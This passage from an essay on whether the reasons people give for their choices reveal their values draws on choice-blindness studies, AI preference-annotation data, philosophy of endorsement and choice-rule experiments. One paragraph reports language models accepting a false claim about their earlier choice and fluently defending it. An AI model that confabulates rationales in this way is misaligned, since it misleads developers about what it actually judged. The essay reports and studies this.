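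In one case, an annotator had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed her the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. She praised it as specific and accurate. If she values accuracy, she did not apply that value very carefully here.

Wu also had several language models judge which response each justification was about:

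| What the justification followed | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| The original response | 69 | 34.5% |
| Neither (vague praise) | 71 | 35.5% |
| The annotator pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

Of the 111 justifications that followed one response and did not mention a swap, 62 percent followed the response the annotator had picked, even though it was no longer on the screen. The need to defend the displayed response was therefore far from the only influence, although the 91 percent figure alone would suggest that annotators mostly praise whatever is in front of them. The exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern, because sorting the justifications required judgement and a second round of model raters moved 13 of them out of the group that followed the swapped response.

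A justification that follows the original response does not necessarily reflect a value, because the annotator may just remember what she read. Vague praise such as "Good response. I like it" is not much use either, since it names no value. "More accurate" names one, but on its own it would fit either response. Annotation platforms often keep both responses in view, which would make such mistakes less likely than in Wu's experiment.

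Language models can also produce this kind of defence. Wu had fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 choose between responses, then calmly told them they had preferred the other one and asked them to elaborate. With their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. When the earlier turn contained only the choice, the rate for DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine, rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Some models evidently relied on their own earlier text to correct the mistake. A developer who shows a model a label and then asks for a rationale may therefore get a fluent defence of that label, even if the model would have chosen a different one.

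### Who is listening

People may also give a reason for a swapped choice because they don't want to make a fuss. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer-based experiments with 64 people in total, one using photographs of scenes and the other using photographs of women's faces. Participants looked at the picture they had supposedly chosen for five seconds before explaining their choice, while the researchers measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported the swap, and participants said afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them.

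Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the swaps and hesitate to report them. The later admissions support this for some trials. Wider pupils are weaker evidence, since pupils could also widen when people sense that something is odd without knowing what. In Wu's study, too, nine annotators objected to no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end.

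Wu considers the difference unimportant for AI training, because an annotator who notices a swap and stays silent leaves the same data as one who never noticed. But it matters for deciding what a rationale can reveal. An annotator who knows she rejected a response but makes up a reason for choosing it is being polite or finishing the job, not sincerely saying what counted in its favour. Some justifications that researchers have classed as confabulation may be of this kind.

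How people see the listener also affects what they say. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants saw signs that the experimenter was competent or incompetent. The less reliable the experimenter appeared, the more often people reported that the picture they were handed was not the one they had chosen. This need not mean that the others noticed the swap and hid it, since a person who trusts the experimenter has good reason to assume they were handed the right picture.

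But people also produce doubtful reasons when they expect no audience. Keeling cites studies by Wilson, Dunn, Kraft and Lisle (1989), who asked people to think about the reasons for their attitudes just to organise their thoughts, and told them that no one would read what they wrote. People still confabulated. So a wish to impress a reader cannot fully explain confabulation, and anonymity alone would not make rationales reliable.

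Stated reasons reveal the least about people's values when the audience prompts everyone to give the same answer. Annotators who know that their employer wants accuracy have a motive to mention it whatever they value, as in the example where both groups wrote "more accurate" 80 percent of the time. If they don't know what the employer wants to hear, their answers can vary more with their values.

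### Values and perceptions

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, come closest to measuring whether people with different priorities give different reasons. They analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important various qualities were to them in AI responses, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held several conversations and rated every answer. Each conversation began with up to four models answering the same prompt. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite of these first answers on seven qualities, and how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

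These last ratings are stated reasons in numerical form, and they closely followed what people thought of the answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, citing a quality as a reason had an association of 0.55 with perceiving that quality in the answer, but only 0.03 with the text feature the researchers had designed to measure it, and 0.05 with length. The link was also specific to the quality perceived. People who thought an answer was creative cited creativity, but were not much more likely to cite safety.

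Length was nevertheless strongly related to the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, after allowing for other features and the model that wrote them. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. If length causes that impression, a rater could sincerely call a long answer "factual" without knowing that its length made it seem so, much as Sandis's Professor Moody marks down an essay that his mood makes seem pedestrian. Her rationale would describe her perception correctly but mislead a developer who took it as evidence that the answer was factual.

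People's requests in their own words better predicted how much weight they gave to length. Some wrote in their feedback that they wanted shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The weight fell by 0.78 points for each standard deviation increase in how often they made such requests. This held even when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations. The relative importance people had given to the general qualities at the start did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

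This fits the condition for evidence fairly well. People whose ratings rewarded length less asked for brevity more often, and few people would ask for it just because it sounds respectable. The evidence is limited because the researchers identified these requests with word-matching rules that caught only about a fifth of them and sometimes flagged feedback that contained none. The general priorities were also informative, since people who rated a quality as relatively important gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. But those priorities revealed little about length, which the survey did not mention.

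People's reasons were also fairly consistent. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves, the reasons in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.55 to 0.76, depending on the quality in question. Part of this consistency came from a habit of giving high or low ratings overall, and removing that effect lowered the correlations to 0.29 to 0.54. We would expect such stable differences between people if values influence reasons, but people may also just habitually give the same reasons. When the researchers added a person's reasons from other conversations to a model that predicted which answers they would prefer, its accuracy did not improve. Adding their concrete feedback raised it by 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8 percent.

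None of these figures shows that a reason was idle, because nobody changed a perceived quality to see whether the choice would change. The 0.55 association is also easy to overinterpret, because participants rated the answer and their reasons for choosing it in the same sitting and in nearly the same words ("This response..." and "I chose this response..."). They may have reported a real connection between the two, repeated themselves, or decided afterwards that the answer they preferred must have had the qualities they admire.

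The correlations also can't show what people would endorse. If two participants learned that their ratings reward length, one might say she wants the detail and is happy to read more for it, while the other might be annoyed that padding had impressed him. A request for a shorter answer could express a settled view of how an assistant should write, or only impatience at the end of a long session. To find out, someone would have to show people the pattern in their choices and ask whether they want it to continue.

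## The endorsement view: a reason records what the person stands behind

A rater who finds out that she gives higher scores for length has learnt something about what moves her, but she may or may not be content to be moved by it. On the endorsement view, her values show in what she would stand behind on reflection.

The view has no single author. It comes mainly from work on free will and self-knowledge by Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and Richard Moran, none of whom was writing about AI or annotators.

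### Frankfurt: wanting to be moved by a desire

Frankfurt (1971, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) argues that what makes someone a person is caring about which of their desires moves them. He calls a desire to do something a *first-order desire*, and a desire to have some desire a *second-order desire*. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire if he wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, even if he has no wish to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a desire they already have to be the one that makes them act.

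Frankfurt compares two addicts who both give in every time. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. According to Frankfurt, this makes that desire "more truly his own", so the addict can say that a force other than his own drives him to the drug. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, may feel the same two desires but does not care which wins. Someone who knew only when each man took the drug could not tell them apart.

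A third addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The addiction is strong enough to make him take the drug whatever he thinks of it, so his approval makes no difference to what he does. Frankfurt still holds that the addict has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him. Frankfurt is inclined to say that the craving wins both because the man is addicted and because he approves of it.

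The annotator picked a response for its position and then wrote "more accurate". On Frankfurt's account, her idle reason expresses something truly her own if she already cares about accuracy and wants that concern to decide comparisons like this one. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy, but thinks it might be interesting to care, is more like the doctor. The condition is still easy to meet, because Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake.

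### Watson: valuing and merely wanting

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, starts from what a person thinks is good, which can differ from what he wants. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value in the injury, not even a small benefit that the costs outweigh. Watson also contrasts two men who have sexual desires but abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, but thinks he is giving up something good. The other believes that his desires are the work of the devil, and sees no loss in denying them.

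For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would set out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as making up a good and defensible life. He admits that few people have a coherent life plan, but thinks that everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend. People combine these with their factual beliefs to judge what is best to do, all things considered. The considerations that actually move them may be different.

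In these terms, the shopper's reason expresses a value if she would count a fine knit in a pair's favour when working out which pair was best, even if the knit did not affect which pair she picked up. The pair's position did affect her choice, but she would give position no weight in that judgement.

Watson's distinction also gives us reason to be careful with respectable answers. Someone raised to think divorce is always wicked may still recoil from it and feel guilty at the thought, even after coming to see no justification for staying married. Watson denies that such a person values avoiding divorce. The aversion is just left over from their upbringing. An annotator who writes "polite" may likewise be repeating what her teachers praised. To find out whether she values politeness, she would have to ask herself what is good about it.

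### Moran: making up one's mind

Moran's work helps explain why a person's own word should carry special weight here. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a summary of his 2001 book, Moran (2004) distinguishes theoretical questions about one's own mind, which call for a discovery, from deliberative ones, which call for a decision. Someone who stops in the middle of a room and wonders, "What was I about to do?" is asking a theoretical question, while "What am I going to do now?" is a deliberative one.

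People often answer questions about their beliefs by deliberating. A woman who wonders whether she believes it will rain normally looks at the sky rather than searching her mind for a belief about rain. Moran calls this *transparency*, because she answers a question about herself by answering one about the world. An *avowal* is a statement of one's own attitude, reached in this way.

If "why did you choose this pair?" is a theoretical question, the shopper answers it wrongly. But she may hear it as a question about what can be said for the pair, as Bortolotti's Swati does, and answer by looking at the stockings. Strijbos and de Bruin quote Moran's suggestion that a person's authority over his beliefs may rest less on his knowing best what he thinks than on what he thinks being "his business". On this account, a reason that did not cause the choice expresses a value if, in giving it, the shopper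 makes up her mind that a fine knit is good in stockings.

The Brains Blog's *Authoring choices and constructing the self* goes further, proposing that Nisbett and Wilson's participants authored their choices by giving what they took to be their best reason. It seems safer to say that the shopper authors her present opinion about knit, because nothing she says now can change why she picked up the pair a minute ago.

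Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, writes that avowals have authority only to the extent that the person's reasons determine their attitudes, a capacity he calls "partial, fragile, and imperfect". If the shopper would think just as highly of fine knits whatever reasons she found for or against them, she has not made up her mind in his sense. So causes still matter to Moran, but her reasons have to shape her present attitude, not her earlier choice.

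Outside influences can also affect the deliberation itself. Strijbos and de Bruin cite an experiment by Schnall and colleagues (2008), in which people who read a story at a disgustingly dirty desk judged the behaviour in it more wrong than people at a clean desk did. If effects like this are real, people can make up their minds sincerely even when their surroundings partly determine their verdict.

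### A working definition

These three accounts suggest a definition: a stated reason expresses a person's value if, after informed reflection, they would give it weight and want it to guide choices of this kind.

The definition concerns the consideration the person names, not the claim that the chosen option satisfied it. If the shopper learned that all four pairs were identical, she would drop her claim about the pair she chose, but she could still hold that a finer knit makes stockings better.

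A person can give a reason weight without letting it decide the choice. The shopper may value a fine knit and still buy the coarser pair because it costs half as much. But she must also want knit to guide her, which rules out someone who agrees that a fine knit is a merit but is happy to ignore it. The phrase "choices of this kind" matters because few people want a consideration to guide everything they do. An annotator might want answers about train times to be short, but not letters of condolence.

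To be informed in this sense, a person needs to know what the options were like and, as far as anyone can tell, what moved her to choose. She need not have reflected yet, because the definition depends on what she would say if she did.

### At the moment of speaking and on reflection

People can sincerely stand behind a reason when they give it and reject it later. Suppose that, at the end of a long session, an annotator compares two answers to a question about taking a painkiller with alcohol. One is three lines long, and the other fills a page and includes a warning for people with liver disease. She picks the short one and writes "gets to the point", and she means it. The next morning she rereads both and says she no longer stands behind that reason for medical questions, because she would rather people got the warning.

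Watson describes desires that affect a person's judgement only while they last. Before and after, the person judges differently, and may regret having been influenced. He says valuing a meal when hungry is different, because people can see the point of eating when hungry even when they are full. Similarly, our annotator might say when rested that tired readers deserve short answers. Her remark from the evening before would then express a settled view about what suits a tired reader after all.

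We cannot tell from the words "gets to the point" which of these is true. If she writes her rationale straight after choosing, the same tiredness can affect both the choice and what she writes.

### Why the cause of the choice may not matter

Suppose someone convinces the shopper that position decided her choice. She would probably call position a silly way to choose stockings and say she still prefers a fine knit. Hardly anyone would conclude instead that they like things on the right. A recruiter who learns that bias put Tim ahead of Arya would, we can hope, disown the bias and still think that experience matters. In both cases the person rejects the factor that caused the choice and still endorses one that did not affect it.

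On the causal view, the shopper's remark about knit would not express her values, because knit did not affect her choice. That seems too strict if, after learning this, she would keep the reason and still want knit to affect her next choice.

Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers did not test how often people respond like this, because nobody persuaded the shoppers that the items' position had decided their choice and then asked whether they still cared about knit. Experiments that confront people with a conflict between a choice and a principle come closer to testing it.

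People will sometimes give up their stated reason when they learn what caused their choice. A man who says he chose a café for its coffee may realise that he chose it because it smelt like his grandmother's kitchen. If he is glad that this moved him and happy to choose the same way again, the hidden cause expresses something he values. By contrast, a participant in the admissions study by Hodson and colleagues might discover that she ranked test scores first only because that counted against a Black applicant, and conclude that she has no real opinion about test scores. So causes matter on the endorsement view too, because they give the person information to reflect on.

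### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy from Missouri, helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses the moment when Huck feels guilty for helping to deprive Jim's owner of her property, since she never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. But when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't get the words out, and tells them the man is white. He believes he has done wrong because he "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit".

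Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in, and that only his feeling for his friend weighs against it. If a person's values are what he stands behind, Huck seems to value the property rights of slave owners, and his loyalty to Jim looks like a lapse. But most readers would say that this loyalty shows the best of him.

According to *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck constantly notices things on the journey that show Jim is a person like himself, though he never reflects on them. In her view, when Huck protects Jim, he is responding to a good reason that he could not have stated, and he deserves praise for it. James Montmarquet disagrees because Huck does not believe that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck against Montmarquet.

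A defender of the endorsement view could answer that what Huck deserves praise for is a separate question from what he values. But it would be odd if his values had nothing to do with the best thing he does. A better reply is that Huck has not reflected. Bennett remarks that Huck cannot conceive of any morality except the one he grew up with, so when it conflicts with his feelings he gives up on morality instead of revising it. It never occurs to him that nobody can own a person. Other people do revise their principles when their feelings conflict with them. Bennett's example is the poet Wilfred Owen, an enthusiastic soldier whom the First World War turned into something close to a pacifist.

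We don't know that Huck would have done the same. Clarke points to the end of the novel, where Jim is a prisoner again and Huck helps Tom Sawyer turn the rescue into a game. They fill Jim's cabin with rats and snakes, and they hide a piece of brass candlestick in his food. It badly damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Clarke doubts that Huck ever recognises Jim as a person. He also notes that when Jim talks of freeing his children, Huck sympathises with the man who owns them. If Huck had been more reflective, he might have found better arguments for slavery instead of rejecting it.

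Letting feeling overrule principle doesn't solve the problem either. Bennett describes a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. Pity makes her want to keep hold of him, but she would be wrong to give in to it. His example of the opposite danger is Heinrich Himmler, who felt some of the horror of mass murder and overrode it in the name of duty. Bennett recommends testing principles against sympathies without giving sympathies "a blank cheque".

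On the endorsement view, then, reflection has to take in what people do and feel as well as what they can defend. If Huck treats everything he did for Jim as weakness, he ignores some of the best evidence of what he cares about. An annotator could make a smaller mistake of the same kind. She might choose the gentler of two replies to a bereaved user and then write "more accurate" because her instructions mention accuracy. On reflection, she might decide that her choice was wiser than her rationale.

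### Why a person's endorsement should have authority

Frankfurt uses desires about desires to explain which desires are truly a person's own. Watson objects that a second-order desire is just one more desire, and that adding it to a conflict gives us no reason to think it represents the person better than the others do. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, and not care which of them prevails. Appealing to a third order raises the same problem again.

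Frankfurt had seen the difficulty and thought that a decisive commitment could end the series of higher-order desires. If a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he has already decided that no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary. He adds that if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, without needing orders of desire.

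In Watson's account, people usually begin by asking what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. Once they judge that something is worth doing, they want to act on the desire to do it. These judgements are special because they form the standpoint from which a person assesses everything else. She can reject any part of that standpoint, but only by relying on some other part. Watson's account is a stronger basis for the endorsement view than Frankfurt's hierarchy because it explains why someone would want a consideration to guide her.

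The endorsement view does not explain why we should trust judgements that other people have instilled. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* describes a society that conditions its members to enjoy their place in it. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether these people might have exactly the second-order volitions that Frankfurt describes. He concedes in a footnote that his own theory has the same problem.

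Requiring people to be informed helps when they would be dismayed to learn where a value came from, but not when someone's conditioning goes so deep that she could hear the whole story and still approve. A defender of the endorsement view can say that this person does value what others trained her to value, and that they wronged her by training her. That seems right as a description of her, but it means we cannot assume that an endorsed value is good, or even that she came by it fairly.

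### Sincere words that never govern conduct

Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a parent who concludes after honest thought that time with the children matters more than promotion, and then keeps working late. Whenever the other parent complains, the first thinks it through again and reaches the same conclusion, until eventually the other parent stops listening. If sincerely avowing a value were enough to have it, people could have admirable values all their lives without acting on any of them.

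Watson thinks that to value something is partly to want it, so if an alleged value never inclined someone to act in suitable circumstances, that would count against their having it. But someone can be inclined to act and still fail. Frankfurt's unwilling addict fails every time to resist the drug, yet we believe he wants to resist because we see him struggle. The parent might similarly feel torn at six o'clock, go home early one Friday in five, or ask for shorter hours. If the parent does none of this and is untroubled by missing every school play, the conclusion about the children probably did not express a value the parent holds.

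This brings the endorsement view close to the weaker causal premise that a value must move a person at some time, given the opportunity. The two can still differ over what conduct shows. A parent who goes home early one Friday in five does not necessarily value work four times as much as the children. On the endorsement view, those Fridays are evidence that the parent is sincere about valuing the children, while the late evenings may show only a strong habit. The constitutive view adds that avowing a value can help change later conduct, although this parent's avowals have clearly had little effect so far.

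### How much reflection, and what kind?

The definition includes the words "informed and reflecting", but different kinds of reflection could lead the same person to different values. Suppose our annotator spends a month reading about patients harmed by bad medical advice, and comes to put accuracy above everything. If she had spent that month answering a helpline, where callers stopped listening as soon as an answer became complicated, she might have put plainness first. Even if she did both, the order could matter, because the first experience would affect how she interpreted the second. She need not make a factual or logical mistake in either case.

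More information may not remove the difference. Someone who knew all the relevant facts would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for plainness. And a being that could keep every relevant fact in mind at once might be so unlike the annotator that we could learn little about her preferences from its own.

Letting the person choose how to reflect may not identify a good method, because her present ideas about good reflection may conflict with one another or be as hasty as her other opinions. If we ask how she would choose to reflect after reflecting well, we assume we already know what good reflection is, which is what we were trying to determine. Nor is a method shown to be good because it leads people to approve of it, since thoroughly indoctrinated people would presumably recommend their indoctrination.

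A defender of the endorsement view can accept some vagueness. Probably no sensible method of reflection would lead the shopper to value position in a row, or the annotator to stop caring whether medical advice is right, so in such cases it does not matter which method we choose. Where sensible methods disagree, as they may about plainness and accuracy, there may be no fact about what the annotator would endorse. A researcher who picked one method and reported its result as the annotator's true values would be making part of the decision for her.

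### What would count as evidence

A sincere rationale shows what an annotator was willing to stand behind when she wrote it. That is at best a sign of what she would endorse on reflection. To learn more, a researcher could show her the same two responses on another day, in the opposite order, and point out any pattern in her earlier choices, such as a tendency to prefer longer answers. The researcher could then ask whether she wants to keep that pattern, and for which kinds of question.

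The researcher would need to word the description carefully, because most people will disown a pattern if she calls it a bias. A fairer description would let the participant say that she likes the extra detail. The researcher could also vary the order in which the participant learns things, to see whether her answer holds, and then check whether that answer influences her later choices.

Even good evidence that a person endorses a value may not show how much of it she would give up for another, which is what a developer most needs to know. Suppose 90 percent of annotators would endorse accuracy on reflection, and that they are twice as likely as the rest to write "more accurate". By the same rule for revising odds as before, reading the phrase raises the probability that its writer endorses accuracy only from 90 to about 95 percent. The phrase doesn't show how much accuracy she would give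 up for a clearer or kinder answer, which is harder to find out. To show that, she would have to compare responses in which accuracy competes with clarity or kindness, and then say whether she still approves of the trade-offs she made.

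## Whether people keep the principle or the choice when shown that they conflict

Economists who study risky decisions have already run a version of this test. They show someone a principle she has accepted and a choice of hers that breaks it, then let her change the principle, the choice, both or neither. On the endorsement view, a person's values are what she would stand behind after informed reflection. Her response is therefore more direct evidence of her values than a rationale, because someone writing a rationale can easily overlook a conflict between her reason and her choice.

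In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some hypothetical gambles, and Savage's answers broke a principle of his own theory of rational choice. After thinking it over, Savage changed his answers and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable and the principle was wrong. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais meant the gambles as an argument about how a rational person would choose, not as a description of how people do choose.

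### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck put 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, in Savage's position. The participants made decisions about lotteries with prizes from $0 to $30, and each received the outcome of one of their decisions, chosen at random.

In the first stage, participants considered six general rules for choosing between lotteries:

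- *Transitivity*: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if you choose A from A, B and C, choose A when only A and B are on offer.
- *Consistency*: if you choose A over B once, always choose A over B.
- *Dominance*: if A gives you a better chance than B of winning more than any given amount, choose A.
- *Independence*: if you choose A over B, also choose a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C. For example, prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
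- *Branch independence*: if you choose a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C, don't change your mind when D replaces C in both.

Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so people judged each rule without knowing the prizes. They then decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Suppose a participant accepted transitivity, and the draw picked that decision for payment. If she then chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would play A for her without asking her to compare it with C. If she had not accepted the rule, she would choose between A and C herself. Accepting a rule could therefore determine which lottery she got.

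People might still accept rules to please the experimenters or to save themselves a decision. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck added a deliberately unappealing control version of each rule, with the conclusion reversed. Under the control version of transitivity, someone who chose A over B and B over C should choose C over A. The researchers also mixed in six meaningless rules to make the pairing of rules and controls harder to notice.

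On average, about 85 percent of participants accepted each standard rule, and about 10 percent accepted each control. For transitivity, the figures were 83 and 11 percent. Most people were evidently judging what the rules would do.

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck took many of these choices from earlier experiments in which people often broke the rules. Participants broke a rule 30 percent of the time if they had accepted it and 24 percent of the time if they had not. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. These group figures provide no evidence that accepting a rule helped people follow it.

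The third stage showed people where their choices violated rules they had accepted. For example, a participant might have accepted transitivity but chosen A over B, B over C, and C over A. She would then see the rule next to her choices, with a neutrally worded note that the rule implies choosing A over C. She could give up the rule, change any of the choices, do both, or change nothing. Her new decisions could also determine her payment.

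In 468 cases, participants had accepted a standard rule and then broken it. The table gives the percentage of these cases with each outcome. "Other" covers cases in which participants changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

| Rule | Cases | Changed the choice | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All standard rules | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
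| Consistency | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 | 1 |
| All control rules | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |

When people resolved a conflict between a standard rule and their choices, they kept the rule 79 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the control rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, but they don't claim this of violations in general.

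Their experiment is somewhat relevant to the shopper who would still want to choose by knit after learning that position decided her choice. At first, the people who accepted transitivity followed it no better than anyone else. But when they saw that they had broken it, they changed their choices in about 27 of the 41 cases and gave up the rule in only two. A principle that had no visible effect on people's first choices could still lead them to correct those choices.

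However, keeping transitivity does not show which lottery a person likes best. Our participant could satisfy the rule by reversing any one of her three choices, and A, B or C would rank first depending on which one she reversed.

### Why so many people left the conflict alone

Participants left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some did so because they were tired. For a given rule, people left 31 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 40 percent at the last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule. They accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and they left 33 percent unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

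Others may have wanted to keep both the rule and the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention a suggestion by the economist Itzhak Gilboa and his colleagues that a person can favour a rule in general and still want to depart from it in a particular case. Leaving the conflict alone could then be a considered decision, but the data would look the same if the person had left it alone because they wanted to finish the session.

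An online follow-up with 500 people, which tested only independence and its control version, raises a more serious problem. When people had accepted and broken independence, they changed their choices in 31 percent of cases and gave up the rule in 24 percent. With the control version, the figures were 31 and 22 percent. People were just as willing to change their choices to fit a rule that the researchers had designed to be unappealing.

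Participants also answered puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test and similar questions, which have a tempting but wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36 percent of cases and gave up the rule in 17 percent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 percent and gave up the rule in 30 percent. Doing well on puzzles is not the same as thinking carefully about a gamble, and Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into the correlation. Still, it makes it harder to treat a revised choice as a sign of deeper reflection. Some people may have deferred to the rule because they were unsure what they wanted. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and switched them all.

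### The reanalysis and the replication

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran the original analysis on the original data and got the same figures. But they object to the statistical test used to compare standard and control rules. The test treated multiple violations by one participant as if they came from different people. It also gave more weight to rules that featured in more lottery choices. Dominance alone produced 194 of the 468 cases.

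Bayle and colleagues analyzed each of the six rules separately, giving equal weight to each person who had broken the rule. People were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its control for only two rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers conclude that there is no evidence that people regard violations of the other four as mistakes.

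That seems too strong for consistency. People who broke this rule changed their choices in 79 percent of cases and never simply gave up the rule. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that a difference from the control version would be hard to detect, because only 5 percent of participants had accepted that version and they broke it in just seven cases. The doubt about independence is better founded, since the online follow-up had hundreds of cases and found almost no difference.

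They suggest that some rules are too complex for people to see how they have broken them. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of lotteries in the first stage, and people left more of these conflicts unresolved. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with their conclusion that people who keep breaking independence are rejecting it, since a person who cannot see the conflict has not decided to keep her choice despite it.

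Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment in March 2025 with 451 Americans recruited online. They tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Someone breaks this rule if she picks A from A, B and C, but picks B when C is no longer available. Since she did not choose C when she could, it is hard to see why removing it should make B better than A. This time 78 percent of people accepted the rule, and those who had accepted it broke it about as often as those who had not (18 and 19 percent). On average, people who had accepted and broken the rule corrected 21 percent of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7 percent for the control.

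The replication supports the original claim that people treat this rule differently from its opposite, but the effect was much smaller. Participants in the original laboratory study corrected 71 percent of their violations of this rule. By the same measure, those in the new experiment left most of their violations uncorrected after being shown the conflict.

Many participants may not have been reading closely. Fifty-one percent accepted the control version, compared with 12 percent in the laboratory. Since 78 percent accepted the standard version, at least 29 percent accepted both a rule and its opposite. Confronting these people with a conflict cannot show what they endorse, because they accepted contradictory rules before making any choices.

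### A reason to break transitivity

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck made the rules look better than they are by giving people no reason to break them. One such reason is the wish to avoid regret. Consider three lotteries from their experiment. A single draw determines which column applies to all three:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
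|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out might choose B over A, because in the middle column A would leave her with €5 when she could have had €14. She might choose C over B, because in the last column B would leave her with €3 when she could have had €9. But offered A or C, she might choose A, because in the first column C would leave her with €9 when she could have had €24. Her choices form a cycle, which violates transitivity. In an earlier experiment with lotteries with the same structure, 21 percent of 100 people made these choices.

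The usual argument against such a circle is that someone could use it to take her money. If she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, she should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps she would have the lottery she started with and less money. She could reply that nobody is offering her these swaps, and that what she might regret depends on what else she could have chosen. Whether transitivity is worth keeping depends partly on whether that kind of regret is a good reason for a choice.

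Herweg and colleagues changed the experiment in several ways. They left out the control rules, in case these made the standard rules look good by comparison. They called the rules "choice assistants" and used a display that showed which prizes would occur together. In the last stage, participants reviewed all their choices related to a rule at once, including choices that had not broken it.

The 237 participants in the main experiment accepted the rules less often, at rates ranging from 83 percent for dominance down to 40 percent for branch independence. Acceptance again did not predict behaviour. People broke 41 percent of the rules they had accepted at least once, and 39 percent of those they had not accepted.

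Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and had changed her choices to fit it, and intentional if she ended up not accepting the rule and was still breaking it. About a quarter of cases, counting each person once for each rule, fell into one of these two groups, and roughly 70 percent of those were intentional.

The two teams counted different people, so their seemingly opposite results need not conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a chance to revise only to people who had both accepted a rule and broken it. Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never accepted the rule. Someone who rejects transitivity, breaks it and sees no reason to change anything is good evidence that not everyone regards transitivity as a requirement of rationality. But she faces no conflict between a principle and a choice, so her response doesn't show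 which of them people keep.

Herweg and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the people who had accepted the rule at the start. The intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule, from 45 to 13 percent for dominance, 73 to 43 for transitivity, 75 to 45 for consistency, and 91 to 63 for branch independence. Among those whose final position was clear, most kept dominance, while people split roughly evenly between keeping the rule and keeping their choice for transitivity and consistency. This is a much weaker preference for the principle than Nielsen and Rehbeck found, but people did not generally prefer the choice either.

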